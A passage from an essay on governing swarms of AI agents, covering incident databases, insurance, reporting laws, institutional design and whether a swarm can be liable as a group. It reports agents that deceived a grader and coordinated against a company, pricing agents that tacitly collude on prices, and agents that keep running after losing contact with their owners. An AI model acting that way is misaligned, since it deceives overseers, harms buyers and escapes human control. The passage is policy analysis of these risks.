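Those records are incomplete. Reid and colleagues note that public databases mostly contain dramatic failures that made the news, and miss the subtler ones that firms find internally.

*AI doesn't need a mind to run amok* (Azhar, 2026) describes a precedent, the Morris worm. In November 1988 this self-copying program, written by a student, infected about 6,000 computers within a day, roughly a tenth of the internet. The response included setting up a dedicated computer emergency team. A similar team for agents could collect reports in confidence and warn other operators. It would work better for break-ins, which victims want to stop, than for collusion, because the firms that would have to report collusion profit from it.

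#### Insurance

An insurer can demand safety measures before it covers a firm, and can charge more for risky agents. But insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 2 per cent chance per year of a $1 million loss caused by an agent. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 20 claims a year, and between about 11 and 29 in 19 years out of 20. If all the firms use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in about one year out of 50. The average cost is $20 million a year in both cases, but the insurer needs far larger reserves in the second. It may exclude such losses or limit its total payout, and victims would then go uncompensated after the failures that affect the most people.

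### Official responses to the swarms

Some reporting duties already existed when the July incident happened. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. These include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The July agents injured nobody and were mainly trying to deceive a grader, so it is debatable whether the definition covers the incident.

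The Australian government published the 2026 study by Reid and colleagues on 10 August, three weeks after OpenAI announced its involvement in the attack. The study makes no policy recommendations and leaves the question of new laws to regulators and legal scholars.

In Canada, the incident led to calls for stricter regulation. Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, said the concern was not new but models were getting "increasingly close to this frontier" (Wright, 2026, *Why 'AI swarms' have some experts calling for stricter regulation*). OpenAI adopted a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour and, according to Azhar, identified six further incidents. A company's own framework can produce useful disclosures, but the company decides what to include.

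In the United States, much of the argument has been about whether AI companies may coordinate a slowdown. They asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law to do so. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had already sued four companies in September, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Competition law may therefore restrict AI companies that openly agree on a safety measure more than it restricts pricing agents that silently settle on a higher price.

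None of these responses creates a legal duty specific to groups of agents. Most concern the companies that develop the most advanced models and would not affect three retailers with ordinary pricing agents.

### One authority or several

In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) imagine 100 fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten keep fishing and come home with a full catch. If the ten face no consequences, fewer boats will turn back next time. Bariach and Law fear that well-behaved agents will face the same pressure, in what they call a digital state of nature. They want people to invest as seriously in the conditions under which agents interact as in aligning individual models.

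The phrase "state of nature" comes from Hobbes, who thought that people could escape constant conflict only by giving up some freedom to a single sovereign. A single authority over agents could compare cartridge prices on every marketplace and stop a dangerous group everywhere at once. But agents work across borders, and few governments would accept a foreign body with that power. A mistaken order would also stop everybody's agents, and companies could escape control by winning over just one institution.

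Baronchelli thinks it more likely that a few large platforms will each govern their own agents tightly and nobody will be able to settle disputes between them. Platforms can act quickly and already have the data. But if A sold on one marketplace and B and C on another, neither marketplace would have all three prices. A buyer who disagreed with a platform's decision might also have nowhere to appeal.

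Baronchelli prefers to divide powers among institutions, as financial markets do. An exchange can pause trading within seconds, a regulator can investigate for months, and a court can award compensation. No single body could do all three well. In the RealPage case, the proposed settlement came 15 months after the federal lawsuit. That may be reasonable for deciding who broke the law, but it is far too slow to stop a failing market.

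Baronchelli judges any such system by whether a person harmed by an outcome that many agents produced can reach someone with the authority to put it right. The cartridge buyers currently can't, because the marketplace can suspend the agents but might not owe refunds, and a court that finds no agreement can't order refunds under the usual rules.

Other people could have even more trouble finding someone to complain to. Baronchelli cites a study by Laurito and colleagues in which AI assistants choosing between comparable products and papers tended to prefer those that a language model had described. If many employers' agents shared this preference, a job applicant who wrote without AI might lose out with all of them, and no single employer would be to blame for the pattern.

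Dividing powers can also leave gaps between institutions, like those Ruan found around OpenClaw agents. A marketplace that suspends a seller should therefore be required to pass its evidence to the competition authority, and the authority needs a way to reach other marketplaces.

Shipping shows how governing AI agents might work across borders. Tech Policy Press' *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* points to the tracking systems that reveal a ship's owner, position and route, and to treaties that oblige countries to cooperate. It suggests the Council of Europe's AI treaty as a starting point for agents. But many shipowners register their vessels in countries with lenient rules, and an agent's owner could do the same in minutes.

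Divided powers have the best record of the three structures, because stock markets already depend on them. But stock markets have licensed members and a few central exchanges, so agent markets would probably need similar features before the comparison held.

### Could a swarm be responsible as a group?

If no person is clearly at fault, a court might treat the group itself as responsible, as it does with companies. The philosopher Christian List, who helped develop the idea of group agency, discusses this in *Q&A* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026). List says a group is an agent only if it represents its surroundings in some way, has goals and can act on its surroundings to pursue them. A company can meet all three conditions, but a crowd moving through a square can't, even if it forms patterns nobody planned.

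List's work with the philosopher Philip Pettit shows why a group's decision may not reduce to its members' decisions. Suppose three agents must decide whether to use a supplier, and the rule is to use it only if it is both reliable and fairly priced.

| | Reliable? | Fairly priced? | Use the supplier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
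| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the agents vote on the two questions and then apply the rule, the group uses the supplier, although two of its three members would have refused. An investigator who asked which agent made the decision would get no good answer.

The July swarm met List's conditions at least partly. Its message board gave agents a shared picture of the situation, and hundreds of them pursued a common plan against an outside company. In *AI*, an earlier essay on the swarm, Baronchelli argues that this needed no commander or central mind, because useful information could persist and travel between agents. *When Models Identify as a Swarm*, a forum post, offers the hypothesis that conversation on the board led agents to see themselves increasingly as members of a collective. But the agents also pursued their own scores and overwrote one another's work.

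The cartridge agents are much closer to a crowd. Each has its own goal and its own view of the market, and they share no plan. Treating them as a group agent would stretch that concept too far, so it would not help the buyers.

Even a swarm that qualified would be hard to punish. Corporate liability works because a company has assets to lose and managers who want to keep them. List asks what a court could take from an AI system. Shutting down a swarm would prevent further harm, but it would not compensate anyone and might not deter other swarms.

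The main objection to group responsibility is that it could let owners escape liability. Suppose a company gives a swarm its own legal identity and $10,000, and the swarm causes $1 million of damage. If only the swarm is liable, the victims lose $990,000 and the company keeps whatever it earned from the work. Air Canada tried a similar defence in 2024, when it argued before a Canadian tribunal that it was not responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about a refund. The tribunal understood the airline to be treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay.

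Limited companies carry a similar risk, which legislators accept because such companies make investment easier. Legislators may soon have to decide whether to accept it for AI as well. Argentina's government has considered giving legal status to companies run by AI. A safer rule would hold a swarm liable in addition to its owner, so that creating a swarm never reduced what the owner owed.

That rule fails if there is no owner left to sue. Reid and colleagues describe agents that act on their own behalf by design, or that keep running after losing contact with their principal. A group of agents with legal status could at least be sued, but its victims would recover only what it held. Lawmakers could require a deposit or insurance before anyone launches such agents, though this would not reach agents launched in secret.
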